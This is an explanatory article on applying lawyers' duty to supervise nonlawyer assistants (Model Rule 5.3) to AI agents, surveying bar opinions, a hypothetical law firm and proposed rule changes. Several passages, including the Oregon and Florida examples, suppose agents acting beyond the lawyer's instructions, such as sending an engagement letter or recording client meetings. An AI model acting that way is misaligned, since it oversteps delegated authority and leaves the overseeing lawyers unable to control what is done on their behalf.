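# How lawyers' duty to supervise nonlawyer assistants applies to AI agents

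## The duty to supervise nonlawyers and how it came to cover AI

Lawyers in the United States may delegate work to nonlawyers, such as paralegals, secretaries, investigators and outside contractors, if they supervise them and take responsibility for the result. This duty appears in Rule 5.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and the states adapt. Since 2024, bar associations have applied the duty, along with the duties of competence and confidentiality, to generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. In 2026, several addressed AI agents, which can act on a lawyer's behalf without a human prompt at every step.

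The duty covers a large number of people. According to federal figures cited in Fucile's *Good Help*, about 750,000 people work in private-sector legal occupations, and roughly half of them are not lawyers.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Each state licenses its own lawyers, and its highest court decides which conduct rules bind them. The ABA's text has no force in a state until that court adopts it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), for instance, took effect in July of that year, about three months after the court adopted it. Courts also edit the text. Fucile notes that Washington has kept an older title for the rule. According to the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Oregon puts the direct supervisor's duty in paragraph (a), while the ABA has it in (b).

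Bar committees publish ethics opinions, which are advisory readings of how the rules apply to practices the drafters did not have in mind. Lawyers and courts give these opinions weight, but the Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) states at the top that advisory opinions "are not binding". Separate disciplinary bodies investigate complaints and can seek penalties ranging from a reprimand to the loss of a licence, and judges can penalise lawyers who appear before them. According to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations (plausible AI output with no basis in fact, such as a citation to a case that does not exist) in a Florida lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar.

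California shows how these bodies interact. In August 2025 the state supreme court directed the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the official comments on the conduct rules, and to consider agents in particular. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) describes three responses by the bar's ethics committee. The committee rewrote the guidance, which needed only the approval of the State Bar's board. It also drafted new comments to six rules, including Rule 5.3, but the court has to adopt those. Finally, it began educating the profession through panels at its annual ethics symposium and an email to every lawyer the state licenses. Public comment on the drafts closed on 4 May 2026. Soon afterwards, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) reported that the committee had issued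 the guidance and that the rule changes were still pending. That summer, California lawyers therefore had new official advice about agents, though the rules did not yet mention them.

### Rule 5.3, paragraph by paragraph

The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, which follows the ABA's wording, covers any nonlawyer "employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer". The rule's three paragraphs bind different people in different ways.

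Paragraph (a) applies to partners and other lawyers with comparable managerial authority. They must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has "measures giving reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. In practice that means policies, training and office systems. Because the rule requires only reasonable efforts towards reasonable assurance, a firm with a sensible system has not broken it merely because an assistant made a mistake. A careless system can still be expensive, as in a Washington case Fucile recounts. A paralegal moved between two firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and the new firm screened the paralegal from the matter shortly after the move instead of before it. The firm kept the case, but only after depositions of its staff and an evidentiary hearing.

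Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The ABA's comment to the rule adds that assistants need instruction in the ethical side of their job as well as supervision. In another of Fucile's cases, a client who was suing the company where he had been a senior executive gave his lawyers files from his time there. Nobody told the paralegal who reviewed the files what to do if they contained the company's privileged messages, meaning confidential exchanges with its lawyers that an opponent has no right to see. The paralegal viewed 972 privileged emails and moved them into the firm's case database. The court disqualified the whole firm, citing paragraph (b) and the missing instruction.

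Under paragraph (c) of the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct itself if it would have broken the rules had a lawyer engaged in it, and the lawyer either ordered it or ratified it knowing specifically what it was. A partner, manager or direct supervisor is also responsible for such conduct if they learn of it while there is still time to avoid or mitigate its consequences and fail to take reasonable remedial action. Fucile writes that a Washington lawyer in solo practice lost her licence this way because she did nothing after discovering that her office manager was systematically overbilling clients.

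Paragraph (c) makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's conduct only if the lawyer knows of it. A lawyer who never learns of the conduct may well have broken (a) or (b) by not checking. In another Washington case, an assistant used a firm's trust account, where a lawyer keeps clients' money, for a private check-kiting scheme. The lawyer did not know of the scheme, but the state supreme court disciplined him for failure to supervise because he knew that he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for trust accounting to the assistant. Lawyers are therefore responsible under Rule 5.3 for their own neglect and for misconduct they knowingly allow, but not for everything an assistant does wrong.

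The burden falls on the lawyer because nonlawyers have no legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. Under a comment in Maine's version of the rule, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, supervision should take account of both facts. If something goes wrong, the regulator can act only against the lawyer's licence. Rule 5.1 is the companion rule for supervising other lawyers. Managers must set up systems that give reasonable assurance of compliance across the firm, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer follows the rules. Unlike a nonlawyer, the supervised lawyer has legal training and can also lose a licence.

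### Competence and confidentiality

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which it defines as the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". What is necessary depends on factors such as the complexity of the matter and the lawyer's experience in the field. Since 2012, Comment 8 has included "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" among the changes in law practice that a lawyer should keep up with. The Oregon State Bar concludes that a lawyer must understand a technology in enough detail to use it within the rules. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a lawyer must understand an AI system's capabilities, data sources and limits before using it, and must still apply independent professional judgment to its output.

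Under Rule 1.6(a), on confidentiality, a lawyer may disclose information connected with a client's matter only if the client has given informed consent, the work implicitly calls for the disclosure, or one of the rule's listed exceptions applies. Informed consent means the client agrees after the lawyer has explained the risks and the alternatives. The rule protects more than privileged information and can cover facts that are not secret in the ordinary sense. Paragraph (c) also requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of this information, and unauthorised access to it. A lawyer who fails to make those efforts can therefore breach Rule 1.6 without telling anyone anything.

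### From secretaries to contractors

The ABA adopted Rule 5.3 in 1983, and its previous code had no comparable provision. The old code imposed a narrower duty, which, according to the notes in Ohio's version, *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.3*, concerned how lawyers selected and trained their secretaries to protect clients' confidences. In 1993, before Ohio had adopted its own rule, the state's supreme court cited the Model Rule with approval as the basis of a duty to maintain office procedures that get delegated work done properly. In 2002 the ABA extended the paragraph on managers beyond partners. According to the reporter's notes in Vermont's version, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, the change made clear that the duty applies to lawyers who run corporate and government legal departments.

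By then lawyers were sending a good deal of work outside their firms, and the American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed the practice in Formal Opinion 08-451, *Lawyer's Obligations When Outsourcing Legal and Nonlegal Support Services* (2008). Its examples ranged from the local photocopy shop to groups of foreign lawyers drafting patent applications. The committee saw nothing unethical in outsourcing so long as the hiring lawyer remained responsible for competent service, and it applied Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to people outside the firm as well as inside it. It worried that the people doing the work might be thousands of miles and several time zones away, and that electronic contact might not be enough to monitor them effectively. It therefore emphasized investigating providers beforehand. It advised lawyers to consider checking references, asking about the provider's hiring practices,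 and looking into the security of its premises, its computer network and "perhaps even its recycling and refuse disposal procedures". It also thought a lawyer should sometimes visit the provider in person.

The same opinion tied the need for client consent to how much control the firm has over whoever does the work, an issue that comes up again with AI. A firm may ordinarily share a client's information among its own staff, because the client implicitly agreed to that by hiring the firm. In 1988 the committee extended this reasoning to temporary lawyers, assuming that the firm controlled them as closely as its employees and could discipline or dismiss them. In 2008 it declined to extend the reasoning to typical outsourcing arrangements, because the firm lacks that control. In those arrangements, the lawyer must obtain the client's informed consent before sending out any protected information.

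Outsourcing kept growing. Firms were using contract medical paralegals to review cases and sending paralegal work to offshore vendors, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Hotline & Opinions*. In August 2012, the ABA revised the comments to several rules to address such arrangements but did not change the rules themselves, according to ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*. The ABA's commission said it was neither endorsing nor rejecting outsourcing. The new comments cover outside vendors, including companies that only store client information.

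The ABA also changed the title of Rule 5.3 that year, from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". Fucile reads the change as meant to stress that the rule applies to independent contractors as well as employees. Oregon followed in 2014, and the history note in the Oregon State Bar's *Or. State. Bar. R. Regul. and Polic. 5.3* (2005) cites "the broad range of nonlawyer services" available to lawyers as the reason. Meyers and Adler (2026) argue in *Who supervises the system?* that the 2012 package partly anticipated AI, since the comments covered technology-enabled services and a companion resolution produced the language on technology in Comment 8. That seems fair, though the drafters were thinking of vendors and data storage, and the title change is weak evidence for much beyond that.

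The last development before AI concerned client intake, the first contact between a firm and a person who may want to hire it. Formal Opinion 506, the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (2023), counts as nonlawyers all employees, agents, contractors and vendors who lack a law licence but work under a lawyer's supervision. They may gather basic facts, run a first check for conflicts of interest, answer general questions about fees and collect a signature on the fee agreement, provided that the prospective client always has the chance to speak with a lawyer. A lawyer has to respond if the caller wants to negotiate the fee, or asks what the agreement means or which legal services to buy. The opinion also briefly mentions firms whose websites present the intake questions, check for conflicts by algorithm and offer an engagement agreement that the client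 accepts with a click. This software was already doing an assistant's work, but it followed steps that someone had set in advance.

### What an AI agent is

The Oregon State Bar defines a chatbot as software that simulates conversation with people, whether it follows a script or uses AI. An ordinary chatbot produces text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then plans steps, uses tools and acts without a human prompt at each step. The tools are other programs, such as a document store, a legal database, a calendar or an email account. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or something stops it. The California Supreme Court's 2025 letter similarly described agents as automated programs that plan and execute tasks with little or no human intervention. The two categories overlap, since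 a chatbot on a firm's website may have an agent behind it.

In an example from Oregon's committee, a lawyer tells an agentic system to "engage a person to become a client". The system creates one agent to collect the person's information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details in the firm's records, and nobody has to approve how it divides the work. If one of these agents calculates that sending the letter would advance the goal, it may send it without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the person who receives the letter may become a client without the lawyer knowing. A chatbot could cause similar confusion by sounding too much like a lawyer, but it could not send the letter itself.

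Routine tasks carry the same hazard. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) quotes the Bar's example of a lawyer who asks a system with broad access to manage a calendar. The system might assign agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. The lawyer did not individually request any of these tasks, and recording a client meeting raises questions that adding it to a calendar does not.

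Agents appear to have reached the products lawyers buy, but the share of firms that let them act unattended is unknown. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar wrote that chatbots without agents were still far more common than chatbots with them. A few months later, California's committee described generative AI products as increasingly including agentic functions, such as repeatedly revising pleadings, preparing discovery responses (answers to the other side's demands for evidence), and coordinating document review and client intake. Neither estimated how many firms use agents. By November Meyers and Adler were describing systems, then entering legal practice, that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. Meyers is the chairman of Akerman, one of the hundred highest-grossing American law firms, and Adler directs its AI governance, so agents may be less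 common in small offices than their account suggests.

### Guidance since 2024

The main documents on lawyers' use of AI, in order of date, are these:

- January 2024: the Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 permits generative AI, subject to the duties of confidentiality, competence, proper billing and honest advertising.
- July 2024: ABA Formal Opinion 512 applies the Model Rules to generative AI tools.
- February 2026: the Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208 covers chatbots and AI agents that communicate with clients and the public.
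- May 2026: the State Bar of California's Practical Guidance replaces a 2023 version and adds a discussion of agents.
- August 2026: National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01, which applies existing duties to generative AI and agents.
- October 2026: the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act".
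- December 2026: the Florida Bar's proposed opinion on agents awaits a committee vote, with a final vote likely in spring 2027, as Robert reports.

None of these documents is a conduct rule. Florida's latest is not yet even an opinion.

### A firm with one agent

Suppose a firm of twelve lawyers uses a single AI agent for three jobs. The agent summarises the 2,000 leases on a group of commercial buildings that one client is buying. For a second client, it drafts a brief that one of the lawyers will file in court. The firm has also given it access to the firm's email so that it can answer people who write in looking for a lawyer.

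The firm uses the agent so that no lawyer has to read all 2,000 leases, but the buyer could lose a tenant if the agent misses a termination clause in one of them. The brief is short enough for a lawyer to check line by line, but it goes to a judge, and the lawyer is responsible for any invented case in it. Intake may be the riskiest of the three jobs, though it looks the least important, because the agent talks to strangers on the firm's behalf while it has access to every client's correspondence.

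If the agent were a paralegal, the lawyers' duties under Rule 5.3 would be fairly clear. The partners would owe the firm-wide measures of paragraph (a), and whichever lawyer assigned each job would owe the reasonable efforts of paragraph (b). Suppose a supervising lawyer checked the sent mail on a Tuesday and found that the paralegal had told a stranger the firm would take her case, and that her filing deadline was Friday. Paragraph (c) would then apply too, because the lawyer would know what had happened while there was still time to correct it, and would be responsible for the paralegal's conduct if they did nothing. But Fucile, writing the year after Opinion 506, thought it clear that Rule 5.3 covers only human nonlawyers.

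## Deciding whether the agent is an assistant, an outside service or a tool

The wording of Rule 5.3 supports Fucile. Paragraph (c) covers the conduct of "such a person", and Florida's version of the rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person. The Florida Bar (2026) also defines a nonlawyer as "an individual" who is not a member of the bar, but only for its chapter on the unlicensed practice of law.

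The bars that have issued guidance on AI agree that a lawyer must supervise it. They disagree about whether the lawyer is supervising something like an assistant, the company that supplies the software, or a tool the lawyer uses.

### How the bars classify AI

Florida's board of governors asked whether lawyers must supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, a notice from an association of professional regulators. Its ethics committee responded in the Florida Bar's *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers’ use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a draft open for comment until January 2024. The committee acknowledged that the rule is about persons but thought many of the standards for assistants "provide useful guidance". But it went further, writing that a lawyer must have policies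 for generative AI, just as for assistants, and "must always review" what the AI produces. The committee added that it makes no difference if another company runs the software, because the duties also extend to nonlawyers outside the firm.

On confidentiality, Florida's committee relied on other precedents, including its opinions on cloud computing, discarded storage devices and overseas paralegals. It therefore treated the software much like an assistant when a lawyer reviews its work, and much like an outside service when a lawyer gives it client information.

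In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's committee applied Rule 5.3 to people. Managers must give the firm's lawyers and staff clear policies and training on generative AI (GAI), and lawyers who hire outside providers must vet them, as earlier opinions on outsourcing required. The committee added that these outsourcing concepts "also apply to GAI providers and tools". Lawyers often mistakenly claim, probably because of the words "and tools", that the opinion declares AI to be a nonlawyer under the rule. Those words do extend the vetting from the company to its product, but the outsourcing checks include references and hiring practices, and the committee did not explain how a lawyer would check those for a tool.

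The Oregon State Bar's committee first cited Rule 5.3 as a source of possible duties over "third parties providing chatbot services". It advised lawyers to look into a vendor's credentials, security policies and hiring practices, and to investigate the underlying products too, because one company's chatbot may run on another's software. When it turned to agents, the committee relied on the duty to supervise under the same rule and called it "prudent" for a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions. This approval step has the lawyer supervise the software itself, which makes sense because a supplier with excellent credentials and careful hiring can still sell an agent that sends an engagement letter to the wrong person.

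The State Bar of California's committee bases the duty to supervise AI agents on competence. In a footnote, it says that it uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense unless it refers specifically to Rules 5.1 to 5.3, and that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Its advice under Rules 5.1 to 5.3 concerns people. Managers should set policies on agentic tools and train lawyers and staff to use them. A junior lawyer must not use an agent in a way that breaks the rules merely because a supervisor said so. On this reading, an agent is a tool that needs more oversight as its autonomy grows.

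The New York State Bar Association lists "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" together in the heading of Guideline 9D. This suggests that the drafters saw automated systems as separate from both nonlawyers and vendors, but thought all three raised related problems of supervision.

### What depends on the classification

The classification hardly matters for the brief in the twelve-lawyer firm. One lawyer asks the agent for a draft, reads it and signs it, and every bar would hold that lawyer responsible for checking it. The intake agent is harder to classify because it answers strangers' emails at night, when nobody in the firm is using it the way the lawyer uses the drafting agent.

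If the agent is like an assistant, Rule 5.3 requires partners to put firm-wide measures in place and gives responsibility to the lawyer with direct supervisory authority over it, though the firm may have to work out who that is. If it is like an outside service, whoever hired the supplier must vet it and monitor its performance. That would do little for a stranger who received a bad email because the firm had set up a sound product carelessly. If the agent is a tool, the duty belongs to the lawyer who uses it, but that could be the partner who bought it, the lawyer who switched it on or the associate who inherits the new client the next morning. California's advice to managers only partly resolves this uncertainty, because the policies it calls for are meant to govern how lawyers and staff behave when they use AI.

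The classification also affects what a lawyer has to do. A lawyer instructs and trains an assistant, but checks an outside service's record and negotiates a contract with it. With a tool, the lawyer has to learn what it can do and check what it produces. All of these can count as reasonable care, but a firm could do one well and neglect the others.

Competence can be a weak basis for discipline, at least in California. The Model Rule requires competent representation, but California's Rule 1.1 prohibits only intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated failures to perform competently. A single lapse of ordinary carelessness in supervising an agent might therefore not violate California's competence rule, while the same lapse in supervising a paralegal could violate Rule 5.3, which requires reasonable efforts. This difference is odd because the state's bar says that more autonomy calls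 for more oversight.

Paragraph (c) is the hardest part of Rule 5.3 to apply to software, because it concerns a person's conduct and an agent is not a person. Florida's committee borrowed the rule's duties to have policies and to review work, but did not mention this paragraph. Treating the agent as an outside service does not help much either, because an email sent by the supplier's product is not the supplier's conduct. A lawyer who discovers the email and ignores it may well violate some other duty, but a regulator would have to stretch the text of paragraph (c) to apply it.

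### Agency law treats software as a tool

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often follow, limits this role to individuals and organisations that can hold rights and owe obligations. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way the user did not foresee.

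The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which almost every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew of it. The drafters still regarded the program as a tool and held its user responsible for what it did.

Calling an agent a tool does not excuse the lawyer. In contract law, that label can even count against the user, who may be bound by the agent's output whether or not the supervision was reasonable. Professional discipline, however, punishes lawyers for their own fault. A firm could therefore be bound by an engagement letter its agent sent even if none of its lawyers broke a conduct rule.

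### How far an agent resembles a paralegal

Meyers and Adler argue that the profession built its supervision rules around people and limited tools, and that agents fit neither category. An agent can carry out a series of tasks by itself, they write, but it has "no license to lose or judgment to train". The lack of a licence does little to distinguish an agent from a paralegal, who has no licence to practise law either. But a paralegal can lose a job, a reputation and a future in the profession, and the fear of losing them encourages careful work even when no supervisor is present. A firm can cancel its subscription to an agent, which may worry the supplier but gives the agent no reason to take more care.

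The ABA's committee relied on this kind of control in 1988, when it let firms share client information with temporary lawyers. That reasoning only partly fits an agent, because a firm cannot meaningfully discipline it. But the firm can cut off the agent's access to email at once, which is more direct control than it has over most temporary staff.

The way lawyers train nonlawyer assistants carries over in part to AI agents. A supervisor can explain to a paralegal once why an opponent's privileged emails are off limits, and can reasonably expect the paralegal to recognise the problem in an unfamiliar form. The firm can give an agent the same instruction in writing every time it runs, but the lawyer has to test whether the agent will apply it to cases the instruction doesn't mention.

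Asking for an explanation works less well with an agent than with a paralegal. If a paralegal reports that a lease has no termination clause, the lawyer can ask where the paralegal looked and how sure they are. An agent will answer the same questions, but its answers are also generated text and can be wrong in the same way as the original report. Florida's committee thought it "virtually impossible" to determine how such a program arrives at a particular result, and California's wrote that even the people who build these products do not fully understand how they work. It therefore makes sense to ask the agent which page of the lease it relied on, since the lawyer can read that page.

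An agent is easier to test repeatedly than a paralegal. Before the agent reads the buyer's 2,000 leases, the firm can give it fifty whose termination clauses a lawyer has already found, then change the instructions and run the same fifty again. A paralegal would remember the answers by the second round.

The results may not last, however. A paralegal's ten years of careful work are decent evidence of how they will work next week, but an agent's record is evidence about the version that produced it, and the supplier may replace that version overnight. This is why California's committee included periodic reassessment in the duty of competence, both when a system changes and when a lawyer uses it for a new kind of task. Supervisors normally check an assistant's work less closely as the assistant proves reliable, but they may have to start again with an agent after an update the firm didn't request.

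An agent may also repeat the same mistake more consistently than a person would. Suppose forty of the leases share an unusual termination clause. Five paralegals dividing the work might miss it in some leases, but one of them would probably mention it to the others. An agent that misreads the clause in one lease could easily misread it in all forty.

### Whether to keep the analogy

The best argument for treating agents like assistants is that the profession has already worked out many of the details. A 1988 Florida opinion allows nonlawyers to conduct a first interview with a prospective client if they make clear that they are not lawyers, only gather facts and pass legal questions to a lawyer. Those conditions would suit an intake agent almost unchanged. According to Robert, Florida's new proposal on agents follows the same approach and recommends telling clients when they are communicating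 with an AI program. Rule 5.3 also gives duties to the firm's managers, who might otherwise leave oversight of a tool to whoever uses it. An agent that answers email also behaves more like a secretary than a search engine.

One objection to treating an agent as an assistant is that Rule 5.3 requires only reasonable efforts because people act on their own and no lawyer can watch a paralegal all day. That reason does not apply to software. A lawyer who connects an agent to the firm's email chooses what it can reach and whether it must wait for permission, so the case for giving that lawyer the same allowance is weaker. Thinking of an agent as a junior colleague may also make lawyers trust it too much. California's committee warns that generative AI encourages reliance because it projects confidence and imitates human responses.

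Treating an AI agent as a nonlawyer assistant seems to fit paragraph (a) of Model Rule 5.3 best, because a firm needs policies and systems for software that acts on its behalf as much as for its staff, and it matters little here whether the software is a person. The analogy fits paragraph (b) if the supervising lawyer tests the agent and limits its access instead of relying on instructions, but it hardly fits paragraph (c) at all. A cautious firm does not have to decide whether the agent is an assistant, an outside service or a tool, since it can vet the supplier, learn how the product behaves and put a named lawyer in charge of the agent. The classification matters more to a regulator, who has to show which lawyer broke which rule.

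### Proposals to amend the rules

California has drafted new comments to six rules. After the state supreme court's letter of August 2025, the bar's ethics committee reconvened its working group on AI, which watched live demonstrations of agents. The committee released the draft comments in March 2026 and revised them after the first comment period. On 12 June it approved the revised drafts for a second comment period, which closed on 6 August. The drafts then had to go to the State Bar's board and the supreme court.

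The revised drafts would treat AI as a tool. Under the new comment to Rule 1.1, a lawyer using AI or any other technology must "exercise professional judgment over all aspects of that use", including its inputs and outputs. The comment to Rule 5.1 would add AI to the matters that a firm's internal policies must cover, alongside conflicts of interest, deadlines and client funds. The comment to Rule 5.3 deals with instructing and supervising nonlawyers who use technology. Although the court had asked about agents, the new comments to Rules 1.1, 1.4, 3.3 and 5.1 do not mention them.

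*Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (Morris, 2026) broadly supports the drafts from COPRAC, the ethics committee, but criticizes the phrase "all aspects" as unworkable for an agent. Taken literally, the phrase could oblige a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can usefully inspect. A looser reading might require the lawyer to look only at the final product, after the agent has already chosen its sources and perhaps contacted someone outside the firm. Morris, a partner at a large firm writing in a personal capacity, would limit the duty to "material aspects" and make clear that these include the system's recommendations and actions. The amount of review would depend on factors such as the system's autonomy and how much harm an error could do.

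Morris also notes that the drafts regulate the people who use AI but leave open what controls a firm needs for a system that acts without a new prompt at each step. Morris proposes adding to the comment on Rule 5.1. Firms' policies would have to account for what an agent can access and whether it can communicate externally, and reasonable measures might include testing, monitoring and a lawyer's approval before any consequential action. Individual lawyers could rely on tools the firm had approved unless they saw warning signs, while managers would remain responsible for choosing and configuring those tools. Morris would not change the draft comment to Rule 5.3. This is a neat solution to the problem of the intake agent, because it makes managers responsible even when nobody is using the agent, without treating the agent as a person.

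Senate Bill 574, as amended in July 2026, might complicate matters because it would prohibit lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. The word "delegating" suggests an assistant rather than a tool. Morris wants a comment explaining that a lawyer who uses technology has not delegated legal practice, provided that the lawyer keeps control of the material legal decisions and approves important work and actions in advance. The bill would also require reasonable steps to verify AI output, which is a different test from professional judgment over "all aspects". It had passed the state senate 39–0 and was pending in the Assembly's appropriations committee in early August.

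Colorado was still gathering information last summer. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for the 24 July meeting of its standing committee on the conduct rules listed three reports: one on the recommendations of the state bar association's AI task force, one on AI-related amendments in other states, and one on proposed changes to the Model Rules. The committee had discussed AI only briefly at its April meeting.

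In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee published a policy paper calling for a national framework on AI within the Model Rules, on the principle that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Two years earlier, the association's ethics committee had wanted "guardrails" for lawyers and warned against rules that "could stymie developments", as quoted in The Daily Record (2024).

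Under a national framework, a firm with offices in several states would not have to treat the same agent as a tool in one state and something like an assistant in another. But states would be slow to adopt it, given that Oregon took two years to adopt even the new title of Rule 5.3 and Washington never adopted it.

There is a good case for keeping the rules technology-neutral. Morris prefers to apply existing duties because a separate AI rule would depend on a "transient definition" of the technology, while duties such as competence and confidentiality outlast particular products. Alabama's bar took the same approach, and National Law Review reports that its opinion creates no new duties. Mohebbi and Brewer, presenting the California committee's argument, write that amendments beyond the comments may become necessary, but that the comments and guidance can remind lawyers of their existing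 duties until AI raises problems that the current rules do not adequately address.

An agent that works unattended arguably raises such a problem already. Lawyers know without a rule that they are responsible for a brief they sign, but they need to be told who is responsible for an email that nobody in the firm wrote, read or asked for. Neutral wording could cover this too. Without defining AI, a court could require a firm's managers to name a lawyer to supervise any automated system that acts on the firm's behalf.

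## Choosing which tasks may be handed over

Putting a named lawyer in charge of an agent does not determine what work the agent may do. For paralegals, the limit comes partly from Rule 5.5, which bars lawyers from practising law without a licence or helping anyone else to do so. A comment to the rule confirms that lawyers may delegate work to paraprofessionals under supervision. Each state defines the practice of law, but the definition usually includes advising people on their own legal position and representing them in court or against an opponent.

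### What a lawyer may give a paralegal

The traditional rule allows broad delegation. Under a guideline of the Idaho State Bar, a lawyer may delegate any task that lawyers normally perform, unless a statute, a court rule or some other authority reserves it for people with a licence. SFPA, a paralegals' association, lists legal research, drafting pleadings, interviewing witnesses and assisting at trials among the permitted tasks. Paralegals generally may not represent clients in court, sign pleadings or take depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. But some government agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, let nonlawyers represent people.

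Under a rule of the North Dakota Courts, a lawyer may not delegate to a legal assistant responsibility for four things: establishing a lawyer-client relationship, setting the fee, a legal opinion given to a client, and the work product. For three of these, the assistant can still do much of the work. A paralegal can research and draft the opinion, for instance, as long as a lawyer answers for it. The North Carolina State Bar's *Guidelines on the Use of Paralegals* start from the stricter premise that a lawyer must not let a paralegal practise law at all. They also forbid delegating the creation of the client relationship.

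Tremblay, a law professor, called the law and commentary on nonlawyer practice "confused and incoherent" well before anyone had to apply it to AI agents. Some authorities allowed nonlawyers to do only preparatory work and prohibited them from discussing legal matters with clients or negotiating on their behalf. Others allowed nonlawyers to do almost anything if a lawyer supervised the work and took responsibility for it. The bars now disagree about agents in much the same way.

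Rule 5.5 is awkward to apply to software because it forbids helping *another* to practise law without a licence, and an AI agent is not a person. The Oregon State Bar warns that a chatbot that tries to give legal advice could implicate the lawyer in unauthorized practice. It cites a joint opinion from the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bars for the theory that the lawyer may be assisting the chatbot's programmer. This is strange, since the programmer may never learn that the conversation took place.

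If the agent is only a tool, the advice is the lawyer's own. A licensed lawyer may give advice by email, so advice sent through an agent might be careless but still authorized. But a stranger who writes to the firm may live in a state where none of the firm's lawyers is licensed. If the agent advises her on that state's law, the lawyers may have practiced there without authority. A receptionist would probably ask where she lived before answering her question, and the firm should make sure that its agent does too.

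### Banning the task or requiring review

In 2024, the Florida Bar prohibited lawyers from delegating to generative AI any act that could constitute the practice of law, such as negotiating claims or "any other function that requires a lawyer's personal judgment and participation". Its new proposal would apply a similar prohibition to agents. Under the proposal, Robert reports, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or engage in activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment. The Bar's ethics committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026.

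ABA Formal Opinion 512 uses similar examples but adds the qualifier "alone." Lawyers may not leave it to AI tools alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or perform other functions that need a lawyer's judgment. The opinion does not say how much a lawyer must contribute before the tool is no longer acting alone.

The State Bar of California regulates how the agent does the work. Lawyers must not let an agentic system make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act as a representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision" and review. The rules for dealing with courts are stricter. A lawyer must approve every document before it reaches the court, and an AI system is barred from filing documents or communicating with the court only if it does so autonomously.

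Here is how each approach would probably apply to the firm's three jobs and to three further tasks that could grow out of them. None of the three bodies discusses these exact cases.

| Task for the agent | Florida | ABA Opinion 512 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the buyer's leases | Yes, if a lawyer reviews the report before the buyer relies on it | Yes, with review suited to the task | Yes, with a lawyer's review |
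| Draft the brief | Yes, if a lawyer verifies it | Yes, if a lawyer verifies it | Yes, if a lawyer approves it before filing |
| Ask a stranger for the facts of her case | Yes, if she knows it is an AI program | Yes | Yes, with supervision |
| Tell her whether she has a claim | No | Not alone | Only with meaningful supervision and review |
| Bargain with the seller over the price of the buildings | No | Not alone | Only with meaningful supervision and review |
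| Question a witness at a deposition | No | Not alone | Only with meaningful supervision and review |

The answers for the leases and the brief are nearly the same. Florida's 2024 opinion specifically mentions due diligence reports, the kind of document the buyer is paying for. It tells lawyers not to encourage a client to rely solely on an AI-generated report that the lawyer has not personally reviewed, but it does not require the lawyer to write the report.

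The disagreement about advice is also smaller than it looks in the table. If the agent drafts an answer to the stranger's question, and a lawyer reads it, corrects the deadline and sends it, Florida would probably treat the answer as the lawyer's advice, as it would if a paralegal had written the draft. The agent could help with the bargaining in the same way, by working out how much the termination clauses reduce the buildings' value and suggesting an opening offer. Florida's ban applies once the agent deals with the other side itself.

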